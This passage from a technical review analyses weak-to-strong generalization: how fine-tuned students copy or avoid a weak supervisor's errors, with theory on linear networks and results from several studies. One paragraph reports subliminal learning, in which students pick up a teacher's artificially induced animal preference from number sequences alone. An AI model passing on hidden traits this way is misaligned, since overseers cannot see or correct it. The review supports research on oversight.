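| Awano and Suzuki | An $s$-dimensional subspace that contains the target direction | The direction itself, from about $s^{3/2}$ weak labels | No. The guaranteed alignment is no better than the supervisor's, up to logarithmic factors |

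## How changing features can absorb the supervisor's errors

In the kernel regime, the pre-trained weights determine how fast the student learns each pattern in the weak labels. Once the features change, the labels also affect the speed, and the student learns patterns with large coefficients faster than those with small ones. This helps the student learn the concept if the concept has a large coefficient, but it hurts if the supervisor's mistake has one.

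### The labels set the pace

Take a network with two trainable weights per input coordinate,

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i b_i x_i,$$

where the $b_i x_i$ are the features and the $a_i$ form the head. The inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The weak labels are $\sum_i c_i x_i$, and $u_i = a_i b_i$ is the student's coefficient on input $i$. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with vanishingly small steps) on half the squared error, each pair of weights follows

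$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(c-u), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(c-u), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{du}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(c-u).$$

The difference $a^2-b^2$ never changes during training, a fact that *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) also uses for networks of this kind. If $a=b$ at the start, the two therefore stay equal, and

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(c-u).$$

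While $u$ is small it grows like $e^{2ct}$, so the coefficient in the weak labels sets the growth rate. From a start of $u_0$, the student has learned half of the pattern at

$$t = \frac{\ln(c/u_0-1)}{2c}.$$

With frozen features the equation is $du/dt = b^2(c-u)$, and the relative speed depends only on $b$.

Suppose the true coefficients are $(1,0)$, the first for the concept and the second for an error pattern, and the weak labels have coefficients $(0.6, 0.3)$. If both of the student's coefficients start at 0.01, the concept coefficient reaches half its value in the weak labels at $t=3.4$, and the error coefficient does so at $t=5.6$. Swapping the labels to $(0.3, 0.6)$ swaps these times, so the student learns the error first. But if pre-training has left the concept coefficient at 0.1 and the error coefficient at 0.001, the student learns the concept first even with the swapped labels,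 reaching the halfway point at about $t=1.2$ for the concept and $t=5.3$ for the error.

The next table compares this student with one that has the same starting weights but frozen features. Both stop at their best moment.

| Weak labels | Start | Supervisor's error | Best error, trained features | Best error, frozen features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3) | (0.01, 0.01) | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
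| (0.3, 0.6) | (0.01, 0.01) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| (0.3, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.001) | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Only the student with trained features gains in the first row, and only the frozen student gains in the second. The frozen student learns both patterns at the same relative speed, while the student with trained features first learns whichever pattern is larger in the labels. Smaller starting weights make this order more pronounced. If both coefficients start at 0.0001, the best error in the first row falls from 0.21 to 0.17.

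In the third row, both students have a gain, but the frozen one does better. Both start at an error of 0.81, slightly below the supervisor's. For the frozen student, reducing the error pattern's starting coefficient tenfold makes that pattern ten times slower to learn. With trained features, the same reduction delays the error by only about 1.9 units of time, because growth is exponential. Good pre-training therefore protects a student less when its features can change.

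Both students eventually learn both patterns and become copies of their supervisor, so it still matters when training stops. The weak labels also don't show which pattern is the mistake. Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical inputs and identical weak labels. Training on one supervisor's labels gives a gain of −1 in the first world and 3 in the second, and no procedure without true labels can tell the two worlds apart.

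Changing features make it more useful to average several supervisors' labels. Suppose one supervisor has an error pattern with coefficient 0.6 and a second supervisor lacks it. At $t=3.4$, a student of the first has the pattern at 0.30 and a student of the second at about 0.01, for an average of 0.155. A student trained on the averaged labels, where the coefficient is 0.3, has it at only 0.063. With frozen features, this student's coefficient would equal the average of the other two. Averaging the labels therefore slows the learning of mistakes that only some supervisors make, though a student trained to the end would still reach the full 0.3.

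Medvedev and colleagues left open whether their lower limit on the student's error extends to networks that change their features. It extends to this network if every coefficient starts between zero and its value in the weak labels. The coefficients then stay in that range, so scaling down the student's output would never bring it closer to those labels. This is the condition their proof places on the student.

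The labels affect speed most when the start is balanced, with $a=b$. In general, the rate is $\sqrt{\delta^2+4u^2}$, where $\delta=a^2-b^2$. If a new head starts at $a=0$ on a feature of size $b=1$, the rate rises only from 1 to 1.56 as $u$ grows from 0 to 0.6, so the student behaves almost as if its kernel were fixed. How much the order can change therefore depends on the relative sizes of the head and the features.

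In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyse a version of this network that is trained on one task until it fits perfectly, given a new head of size $\gamma$, and then trained on a second task. When several coefficient vectors fit the second task's labels, training finds the one with the lowest total penalty, and a coefficient's penalty is smaller if the first task used it. A large $\gamma$ makes the penalties equal, which removes the influence of pre-training. They find that starting pre-training with smaller weights in the earlier layer lets the network both reuse its features and refine them. In their experiments, the same settings also affected image networks and transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

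All of their labels are correct. If a linear supervisor provided the labels instead, the penalties would matter only until there were enough labels to determine every coefficient. After that, the student would copy the supervisor.

### Feature distortion and fitting the head first

Changing features can also do harm when every label is correct. Kumar and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a two-layer linear network $f(x) = v\cdot Bx$, in which $B$ computes the features and $v$ is the head. Each training example changes $B$ by a multiple of $v\,x^\top$. If a direction $z$ is perpendicular to all training inputs, then $x^\top z=0$ and the features $Bz$ do not change. But the same head is used for every input, so once it has adapted to the changed features of the training inputs, it no longer fits the unchanged features in directions like $z$.

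In a small example of this effect, the true function is $2x_1+2x_2$, and pre-training supplies the single feature $x_1+x_2$, which is exactly right. All the training inputs lie along $x_1$, and the head starts at zero. Training only the head takes it to 2, which gives the correct answer everywhere. Full fine-tuning takes the head to 1.25 and the feature's weight on $x_1$ to 1.60. Their product is 2, so the student fits the training data, but its coefficient on $x_2$ is 1.25 instead of 2.

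Kumar and colleagues prove that, even with perfect pre-trained features, full fine-tuning from a random or zero head has a positive error outside the span of the training inputs at every moment of training. Their remedy is to train the head first on frozen features and then fine-tune everything. In the small case, the head reaches 2 and the training loss is zero, so the second stage changes nothing. Their proof that the remedy works covers only perfect features, but they also tested it on ten pairs of image datasets in which the test images differ from the training images, for example by training on sketches and testing on photographs.

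| Method | Average accuracy, same kind of images | Average accuracy, different images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning with early stopping did worse than training the head alone, reaching 61.3% against 67.1%, even when the stopping time and learning rate were chosen using the shifted test data. Full fine-tuning did better on the two shifted datasets that most resembled the training data, so distortion is mainly a risk when a student must extend weak labels to inputs quite different from those it was trained on.

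Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) had found a related loss in language models. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify sentiment, froze it, and trained linear heads for six other tasks. The heads performed worse on features from ordinary fine-tuning than on features from methods that discourage the representation from changing. Tomihari and Sato (2024) later studied the trade-off between familiar and shifted inputs, and Anguita and colleagues cite their paper alongside Kumar and colleagues.

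The remedy's second stage can make the model worse when the labels come from a weak supervisor. The first stage trains the head to the best fit that the frozen features allow. If those features can express the truth, whatever this fit leaves unexplained in the weak labels is the supervisor's error, as in the misfit inequality. The second stage trains on that remainder, so it can only add mistakes. In the three-feature network with truth $x_3$, for example, the first stage ends with no error, and the second stage then fits the supervisor's error.

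If the frozen features lack the concept, the part of the weak labels that the head can't fit contains both the concept and the supervisor's mistakes, and the student can learn the concept only in the second stage, when the features change. Fitting the head first is therefore most useful when the concept can already be partly decoded from the frozen features. This is hard to check with only weak labels, because the accuracy of a probe trained on them also depends on how well the features express the supervisor's errors.

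Fitting the head first can also produce a larger error on inputs the supervisor never labelled than full fine-tuning from a zero head does. Suppose the weak labels in the small case are $3.2x_1$ where the truth is $2x_1$. Fitting the head first also gives a coefficient of 3.2 on $x_2$, which the supervisor never labelled, and this is 1.2 too high. Full fine-tuning from a zero head gives 1.65, much closer to the true value of 2. If the weak labels are $1.6x_1$ instead, the fitted head is closer, with a coefficient of 1.6 compared with 1.08 for full fine-tuning.

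### A student caught between two biased models

In *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) reach a pessimistic conclusion about training on weak labels. They model the strong model before fine-tuning as a mixture of $K$ concepts, such as different personas. Given an input $x$, it uses concept $k$ with probability $\alpha_k$ and answers $\beta_k\cdot x$ plus noise. The $\beta_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The user wants one concept, $\beta_*$. The supervisor always uses that concept but executes it badly, answering $\beta_w\cdot x$ plus noise.

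In their example, the desired concept is talking like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model Falcon-7B answers in pirate style that it was John Wayne, but the actor was Paul Newman. A student should learn the style from this answer without learning the false fact.

Their student fits a linear function to the weak labels, with a penalty $\eta$ on the distance from the original model's average answer, $\beta_s = \sum_k\alpha_k\beta_k$. The penalty stands for the fact that fine-tuning is short and changes the model only partly. On average the student ends at

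$$\frac{1}{1+\eta}\,\beta_w + \frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\,\beta_s,$$

a weighted average of the supervisor and the original model. Both are biased, and under the model's assumptions their biases never cancel, so the student's error stays above zero however many weak labels it has. If the supervisor's only fault is random noise, a student with $\eta=0$ has no bias, though it needs more labels than it would with clean data.

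If the student fits the labels fully ($\eta=0$), it copies the supervisor and gains nothing. For any positive $\eta$, the student can improve on the supervisor, but the proof still rules out an error of zero. Suppose, for example, that the original model gives the wanted concept a probability of 0.4 and three other concepts 0.2 each, and that $\beta_w$ has length 1 and an overlap of 0.8 with $\beta_*$. The next table gives the squared distance of each model from $\beta_*$, which is proportional to its mean squared error.

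| Model | Squared distance from the truth |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor, and a student that copies it | 0.40 |
| Original strong model | 0.48 |
| Student with the best penalty ($\eta\approx0.78$) | 0.28 |
| Linear head on the four concepts' answers | 0.04 |

The student with the best penalty has a gain of 0.12. Some small penalty produces a gain whenever $\beta_w$ has length 1 and differs from $\beta_*$. The "fundamental limitations" that Somerstep and colleagues prove for this kind of fine-tuning therefore limit how good the student can become, but it can still beat its supervisor.

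The result in the last row depends on what the student can represent. The supervisor's bias lies mostly in a direction that none of the four concepts uses. A linear head on the concepts' outputs can't express that direction, so it drops that part of the bias and gains 0.36, equal to the misfit. The student in the proposition can fit any linear function of $x$, including the bias. This flexibility causes its difficulty, and a fully fine-tuned model plausibly has the same flexibility.

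Somerstep and colleagues avoid the bias by changing the labels before training. They show the original strong model some weakly labelled examples in its prompt, ask it the next question, and use its answer as the new label. In the theoretical model, the examples change the probabilities of the concepts but not the concepts themselves. The weak labels are closer to the right concept than to any other (a squared distance of 0.4 against 2 in the example), so the probability of the wrong concepts falls exponentially with the number of examples. The student then trains on answers that have the supervisor's style and the strong model's facts. When GPT-3.5 was given other pirate answers as examples, it named Paul Newman in pirate style.

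The argument requires that the strong model treat the examples as independent evidence, that it already contain the wanted concept, and that the supervisor's bias be perpendicular to all the other concepts. If $\beta_w$ were $0.6\beta_*+0.8\beta_2$, the weak labels would be closer to concept 2, and the refined labels would converge on that wrong concept. Their squared distance from $\beta_*$ would then be 2, compared with 0.8 for the supervisor. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a follow-up that uses a more general version of the framework, finds that both direct training and label refinement are biased. It proves that there is another procedure that converges to the truth, but leaves a practical one for language models to future work.

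Their experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini as students, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10 for content and for style. GPT-4o-mini, trained on labels from Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), scored as follows on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy.

| Training labels | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Labels refined by the strong model | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Weak labels, passed on through GPT-3.5 | 3.79 | 8.42 |
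| Weak labels mixed with the strong model's own answers | 7.92 | 2.38 |

Mixing in the student's own answers acts like a larger $\eta$, and, as predicted, it preserved the facts but weakened the style. In the mathematics tests, direct training on weak labels often left the student worse than it had been before fine-tuning. Somerstep and colleagues count a method as successful only if the student outperforms the untouched strong model. This is a stricter test than the gain, because a student can fail it and still be better than its supervisor.

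### Does more freedom mean more copying?

Students with fixed features can absorb systematic errors too. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study fine-tuning in the kernel regime when the data contain a small minority group, such as cows photographed away from pastures. The share of minority examples can differ between the labelled data used to train the supervisor and the data the supervisor then labels for the student. If the two shares are equal, the student always improves on the supervisor given enough weak labels. If they differ, the gain shrinks as the squared difference grows, and it can vanish even with unlimited weak labels. Liu and colleagues then retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident, which improved results consistently across ten pairs of models.

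Freezing the features does not make such errors easy to find either. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tests a common label filter that keeps the examples the trained head fits best. When wrong labels were spread evenly over the classes, 95.2% of the kept examples had correct labels. When the mistakes depended on the class, that figure fell by 13 points, and it was 68.4% at a more practical setting that kept about 60% of the data. The frozen features were the same in every case, but the head had fitted the class-dependent mistakes along with the correct labels.

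One could test whether changing the features makes a model copy more of its supervisor's mistakes by training a linear head and a fully fine-tuned copy of the same model on the same weak labels, then counting how often each repeats those mistakes. Some recent measurements compare full fine-tuning with LoRA instead, and their results conflict. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that LoRA and similar methods resist label noise better than full fine-tuning when 20% to 60% of the labels are wrong. The reported explanation is that low-rank changes leave less capacity for memorizing individual labels.

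*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) examines a bias that runs through all the training data. A teacher model with an artificially induced liking for owls, cats or dogs wrote 10,000 number sequences, and students based on Qwen2.5-7B trained on them. The students picked up the preference from the numbers alone, about equally at every LoRA rank from 1 to 256. Full fine-tuning transferred less of the preference for owls and cats, but about as much for dogs. When the teacher's preference came from a prompt instead, full fine-tuning barely transferred it.

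The two findings are compatible if random and systematic errors need different amounts of capacity. A consistent bias is a single pattern, and a rank-1 change was evidently enough to encode it. Restricting the student would then do little to prevent systematic errors, and might even favour them by leaving fewer other ways to fit the data. The evidence on systematic errors is thin, because the comparison with the artificially biased teacher used one random seed per animal, and a preference for owls is not a wrong answer to the question the student was trained on.

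## What experiments on language models show

The students in the theorems are linear models or small artificial networks. Burns and colleagues had already compared frozen and fully fine-tuned students at a much larger scale in 2023, using models that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pre-training compute. They tested the students on chess puzzles, on 22 datasets of language questions with two possible answers, and on predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer.

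With ordinary fine-tuning, students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, but by very different amounts. On the language questions, the PGR of the largest students was often above 50%. On chess, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. On the preference task, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

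### Frozen and fine-tuned students on the same tasks

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues froze all the pre-trained weights and trained only new linear heads on a subset of the language tasks. Full fine-tuning gave better results, but the trends with student and supervisor size were much the same under both methods, so they used frozen students to try out ideas quickly.

However, the frozen and fine-tuned students trained on different weak labels, because the supervisors in the frozen runs were also linear heads. A fully fine-tuned supervisor is probably more accurate, which would make its student more accurate even if the student's gain over its supervisor stayed the same. The comparison shows that frozen features can be enough for a gain on these tasks, but not how much of the fine-tuned student's advantage comes from changing its own features.

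A test on images supports the first point more clearly. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The students were linear heads on two frozen DINO networks, which had been trained on images without class labels. They reached 60.7% and 64.2%, so both outperformed the supervisor with fixed features. The second student had the larger gain but the lower PGR (42% compared with 58%) because its ceiling was much higher.

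### Probing the student before and after

Burns and colleagues also tested whether training on weak labels makes a concept more linearly decodable. They averaged results over a subset of the language datasets, where random guessing gives 50% accuracy. A linear probe trained with true labels on the original model's last-layer activations reached 72%, while fine-tuning the whole model on true labels reached 82%. They then fine-tuned the model on weak labels only and used true labels to train a new probe on the resulting activations.

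| Training of the whole model | Training of the final head | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | True labels | 72% |
| Weak labels | True labels | 78% |
| True labels | True labels, together with the model | 82% |

The new probe closed 60% of the gap between the other two. It was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's own output, so the student's features contained information about the true labels that its output didn't reflect. Burns and colleagues relate this to a result by Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), who found that training on biased labels can produce very biased outputs while leaving the desired concepts strongly linear in the features. Burns and colleagues suggest using weak labels to make a concept more decodable, then looking for the right head another way. Finding that head without true labels is still difficult.

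The first and last rows are controls that show how decodable the concept was at the start and what full training on the truth can achieve. Even with these controls, at least two other explanations for the rise remain. The first is that a middle layer may already have encoded the concept well, and fine-tuning just carried it forward to the last layer, the only one the probes read. Probing every layer of the original model would test this.

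The second is that the student may have learned to reproduce the supervisor's answer, which is evidence about the truth. A probe trained with true labels can combine that answer with the information in the old features. Suppose the old features give a score that is right 72% of the time, and the copied answer is a graded score that is right 70% of the time. If the scores have Gaussian noise and independent errors, the best combination is right about 78% of the time. This matches the observed figure even if the student has not formed a better encoding of the concept. To check, one could give the probe on the original model the supervisor's prediction as an extra input and see whether it also reaches 78%.

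Real models' errors are probably not independent, so this calculation shows only that the explanation is possible. There is also direct evidence that these students copied their supervisors to some extent.

### Copied errors and early stopping

Across all three kinds of task, the fine-tuned students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the errors. Burns and colleagues found that on the preference task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen every example once. Memorizing individual labels cannot explain a decline that early, so the student was apparently learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes.

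On the language tasks, stopping at the best time according to true labels raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end. Choosing the stopping time by agreement with held-out weak labels raised it by only about 5 points. On the preference task, stopping at the best time raised the PGR by about 5 points. As in the theory for fixed features, the weak labels were not enough to identify the best stopping time.

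Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of other pre-trained models when fine-tuning data are limited. In these experiments, more freedom to change the features did not lead to more copying, but that may depend on the errors being hard for the student to predict.

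They tested this dependence with linear heads on the frozen activations of a mid-sized model, using SciQ, a dataset of science questions. Each supervisor could use only the first $k$ activations, while the student could use all of them and could therefore represent the supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on its supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. The linear theory predicts both results.

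In a second test, which used full fine-tuning, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt stating the supervisor's answer, so that the student could trivially copy it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The student still had all its pre-trained knowledge of the task, but it now also had an easy feature from which to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues tried several ways of limiting changes to the network, and none helped. Training the head before the rest of the network, which Kumar and colleagues had proposed as a remedy for feature distortion, did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning. Neither did LoRA at any rank they tried. Stronger weight decay or dropout gave no significant improvement. These experiments were preliminary and not carefully tuned, so they are weak evidence against the methods.

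What helped most on the language tasks was changing the labels during training. If $w(x)$ is the supervisor's probability for one of the two answers, the student trains towards

$$(1-\alpha)\,w(x) + \alpha\,\hat s(x),$$

where $\hat s(x)$ is the student's own current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ rises during the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This rewards the student for confidence in its own answer even when the supervisor disagrees. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student copied fewer errors, and for large gaps in size, the advantage of stopping with true labels over stopping with weak ones shrank from about 15 points to 5. The method did not help everywhere, and it performed slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students. When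 the prompt contained the supervisor's answer, the PGR with this method was only about 0.05.

### Gains over the course of pre-training

Yao and colleagues varied the quality of the student's initial features by using different checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pre-training. They tested 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, with models of about one billion parameters as supervisors. The task was to pick the better of two responses, judged on helpfulness in the HH-RLHF dataset and on harmlessness in CAI-Harmless. Each student trained for one pass through 4,000 weakly labelled examples, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

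The earliest checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did not produce a gain. Accuracy then rose quickly, passed the supervisor's and levelled off, with fluctuations between checkpoints. The same final training procedure therefore failed or succeeded depending on how much pre-training came before it.

Yao and colleagues also trained linear probes with true labels on the last layer of each checkpoint. Over the first 50 checkpoints, probe accuracy correlated with the accuracy of the weakly trained student:

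| Student and dataset | $R^2$ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, CAI-Harmless | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Pythia, HH-RLHF | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| OLMo, CAI-Harmless | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| OLMo, HH-RLHF | 0.44 | 0.66 |

Much of this correlation could come from the large difference between barely trained checkpoints and later ones. $R^2$ values of 0.90 and 0.56 correspond to ordinary correlations of 0.95 and 0.75. On CAI-Harmless, the rank correlations are clearly lower than these ordinary correlations, as one would expect if a few very poor early checkpoints strongly influenced the latter. Nearly everything about a model improves early in pre-training, so two measures can rise together without one causing the other.

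Yao and colleagues partly address this by comparing the probe with the model's ordinary evaluation loss, and they conclude that the probe is the better predictor. It clearly is for Pythia, where the loss has an $R^2$ of only 0.26 on CAI-Harmless and 0.37 on HH-RLHF. But the two are practically equal for OLMo on HH-RLHF, with an $R^2$ of 0.45 for the loss and 0.44 for the probe.

If the students were linear heads on a frozen network, as the paper describes them, the experiment does not test the paper's theorem about features that change during training. The correlation would also be less surprising, because the probe and the student would both be linear heads on the same activations, differing mainly in their labels. Any gain would reflect what the features captured in pre-training, since training on weak labels could not change them.

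This description may be wrong. According to the paper's appendix, the models were fine-tuned with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, but the appendix doesn't specify which weights changed. That rate is a hundredth of what Burns and colleagues used for linear heads, and equals the highest rate Mehri and Schütze used to train whole models. If the features did change, the correlation would be more informative, because the probe would be predicting the outcome of full fine-tuning.

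### Which facts a fully fine-tuned model can extend

That doubt does not apply to Mehri and Schütze, who fine-tuned every weight. In their test with animal names, "crab" might stand for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. The training prompts were about an invented novel in which each place has an animal emblem, so the new labels did not contradict real facts. To extend "crab" from Paris to Munich, the model must use what it already knows about both cities.

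Each model saw every training fact 80 times, in four wordings, and the test used a fifth wording. All eleven models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, reached an accuracy of 1.00 on their training facts for all 70 relations. Their success on held-out subjects still varied widely across relations, so one could not tell from the training results alone which relations a model would extend correctly.

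Linear decodability before fine-tuning was a much better guide. Mehri and Schütze took the original model's activations at the last token of each subject's name, compressed them to 16 numbers and trained a probe to predict the original answer. They measured decodability as the probe's accuracy on unseen subjects minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. They chose the layer by cross-validation, which the other two studies did not, so they could find a concept that was decodable only in the middle of the network. They excluded the subjects used to test the fine-tuned model from the probe's data.

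The correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 between this measure and success on held-out subjects could have simpler causes, so they controlled for four:

- how accurately the original model recalls the relation
- the number of possible answers
- the number of training subjects
- how often the subjects occur in pre-training text

With all four controls together, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82. Recall alone correlated with success at 0.63 to 0.74, but only at 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for decodability. A model can therefore recall that Munich is in Europe and still fail to use the fact when it learns something new. The choice of animals as labels made little difference. In the smallest model, labels from 13 other categories of words gave correlations of 0.91 to 0.93.

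When the fine-tuned models were wrong about a subject, their answers also tended to match what a linear probe would have read from the original activations. If a fine-tuned model answers "zebra" for Munich, for example, this translates back into the original relation as "Asia". Mehri and Schütze translated 37,571 errors this way and compared each with several possible explanations, dividing the credit when more than one matched. The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors. The original model's own three highest-ranked answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

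Of the three studies, this one gives the strongest evidence that linear structure from pre-training still matters when all the weights can change. But the evidence is correlational, because Mehri and Schütze did not vary how decodable a relation was to see the effect. Some of the datasets were also small, with as few as 25 training subjects. The study had no weak supervisor, so it could not test whether a model copies a supervisor's errors or outperforms it.

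A supervisor's mistakes may well spread in the same way. Suppose a supervisor gives every Russian city the animal for Asia, including Moscow and Saint Petersburg. If a city's country is as easy to read from the activations as its continent, the student should extend this mistake to other cities in European Russia. Linear decodability would then predict which patterns the student generalizes, whether they are right or wrong. These results alone don't show that the student would prefer the true pattern.

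### Creating or amplifying a linear encoding

The experiments fit the view that fine-tuning amplifies existing features better than the view that it creates new ones. In the test by Burns and colleagues, the concepts could on average be decoded well above chance before any training on weak labels, and that training improved decoding further, though some individual tasks may have started near 50%. Yao and colleagues found gains only in checkpoints that had already developed useful features. When Mehri and Schütze let every weight change and used correct labels throughout, the models still extended poorly readable relations less well. A score that Xue and colleagues compute from activations before fine-tuning also predicted the results of full fine-tuning with some success.

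Weak labels might still be able to create a linear encoding. A network may need far more than a few dozen examples to form a new feature, as Oh and colleagues' student did. Controlling for the number of training subjects lowered Mehri and Schütze's correlations only slightly, to between 0.82 and 0.89, but all their datasets were small compared with ordinary fine-tuning data. They also probed only the original models. Fine-tuning could have made some relations more decodable without a visible change in the model's output, as happened with Burns and colleagues' weakly trained students in 2023. Yao and colleagues also probed the checkpoints before weak training, so only Burns and colleagues measured decodability both before and after it.

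Burns and colleagues' language tasks were also poorly suited to showing that fine-tuning creates new features. They point out that simple science questions like those in SciQ were very likely in the pre-training data in some form, and warn that this could make their results too optimistic. A student that has already read similar questions with their answers has less need to build a new feature.

Features can also improve without weak labels. On the preference task, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses, ignoring which response people had preferred. Fine-tuning on weak labels afterwards gave a PGR roughly 10 to 20 points higher, even though they gave the ceiling model the same additional training. When they also used true labels to choose the best point to stop training, the PGR reached about 30% to 40%. The extra stage used no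 weak labels, so whatever it added to the features did not come from copying the supervisor's errors. However, some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models, which could have given the student information that a real weak supervisor would not provide.
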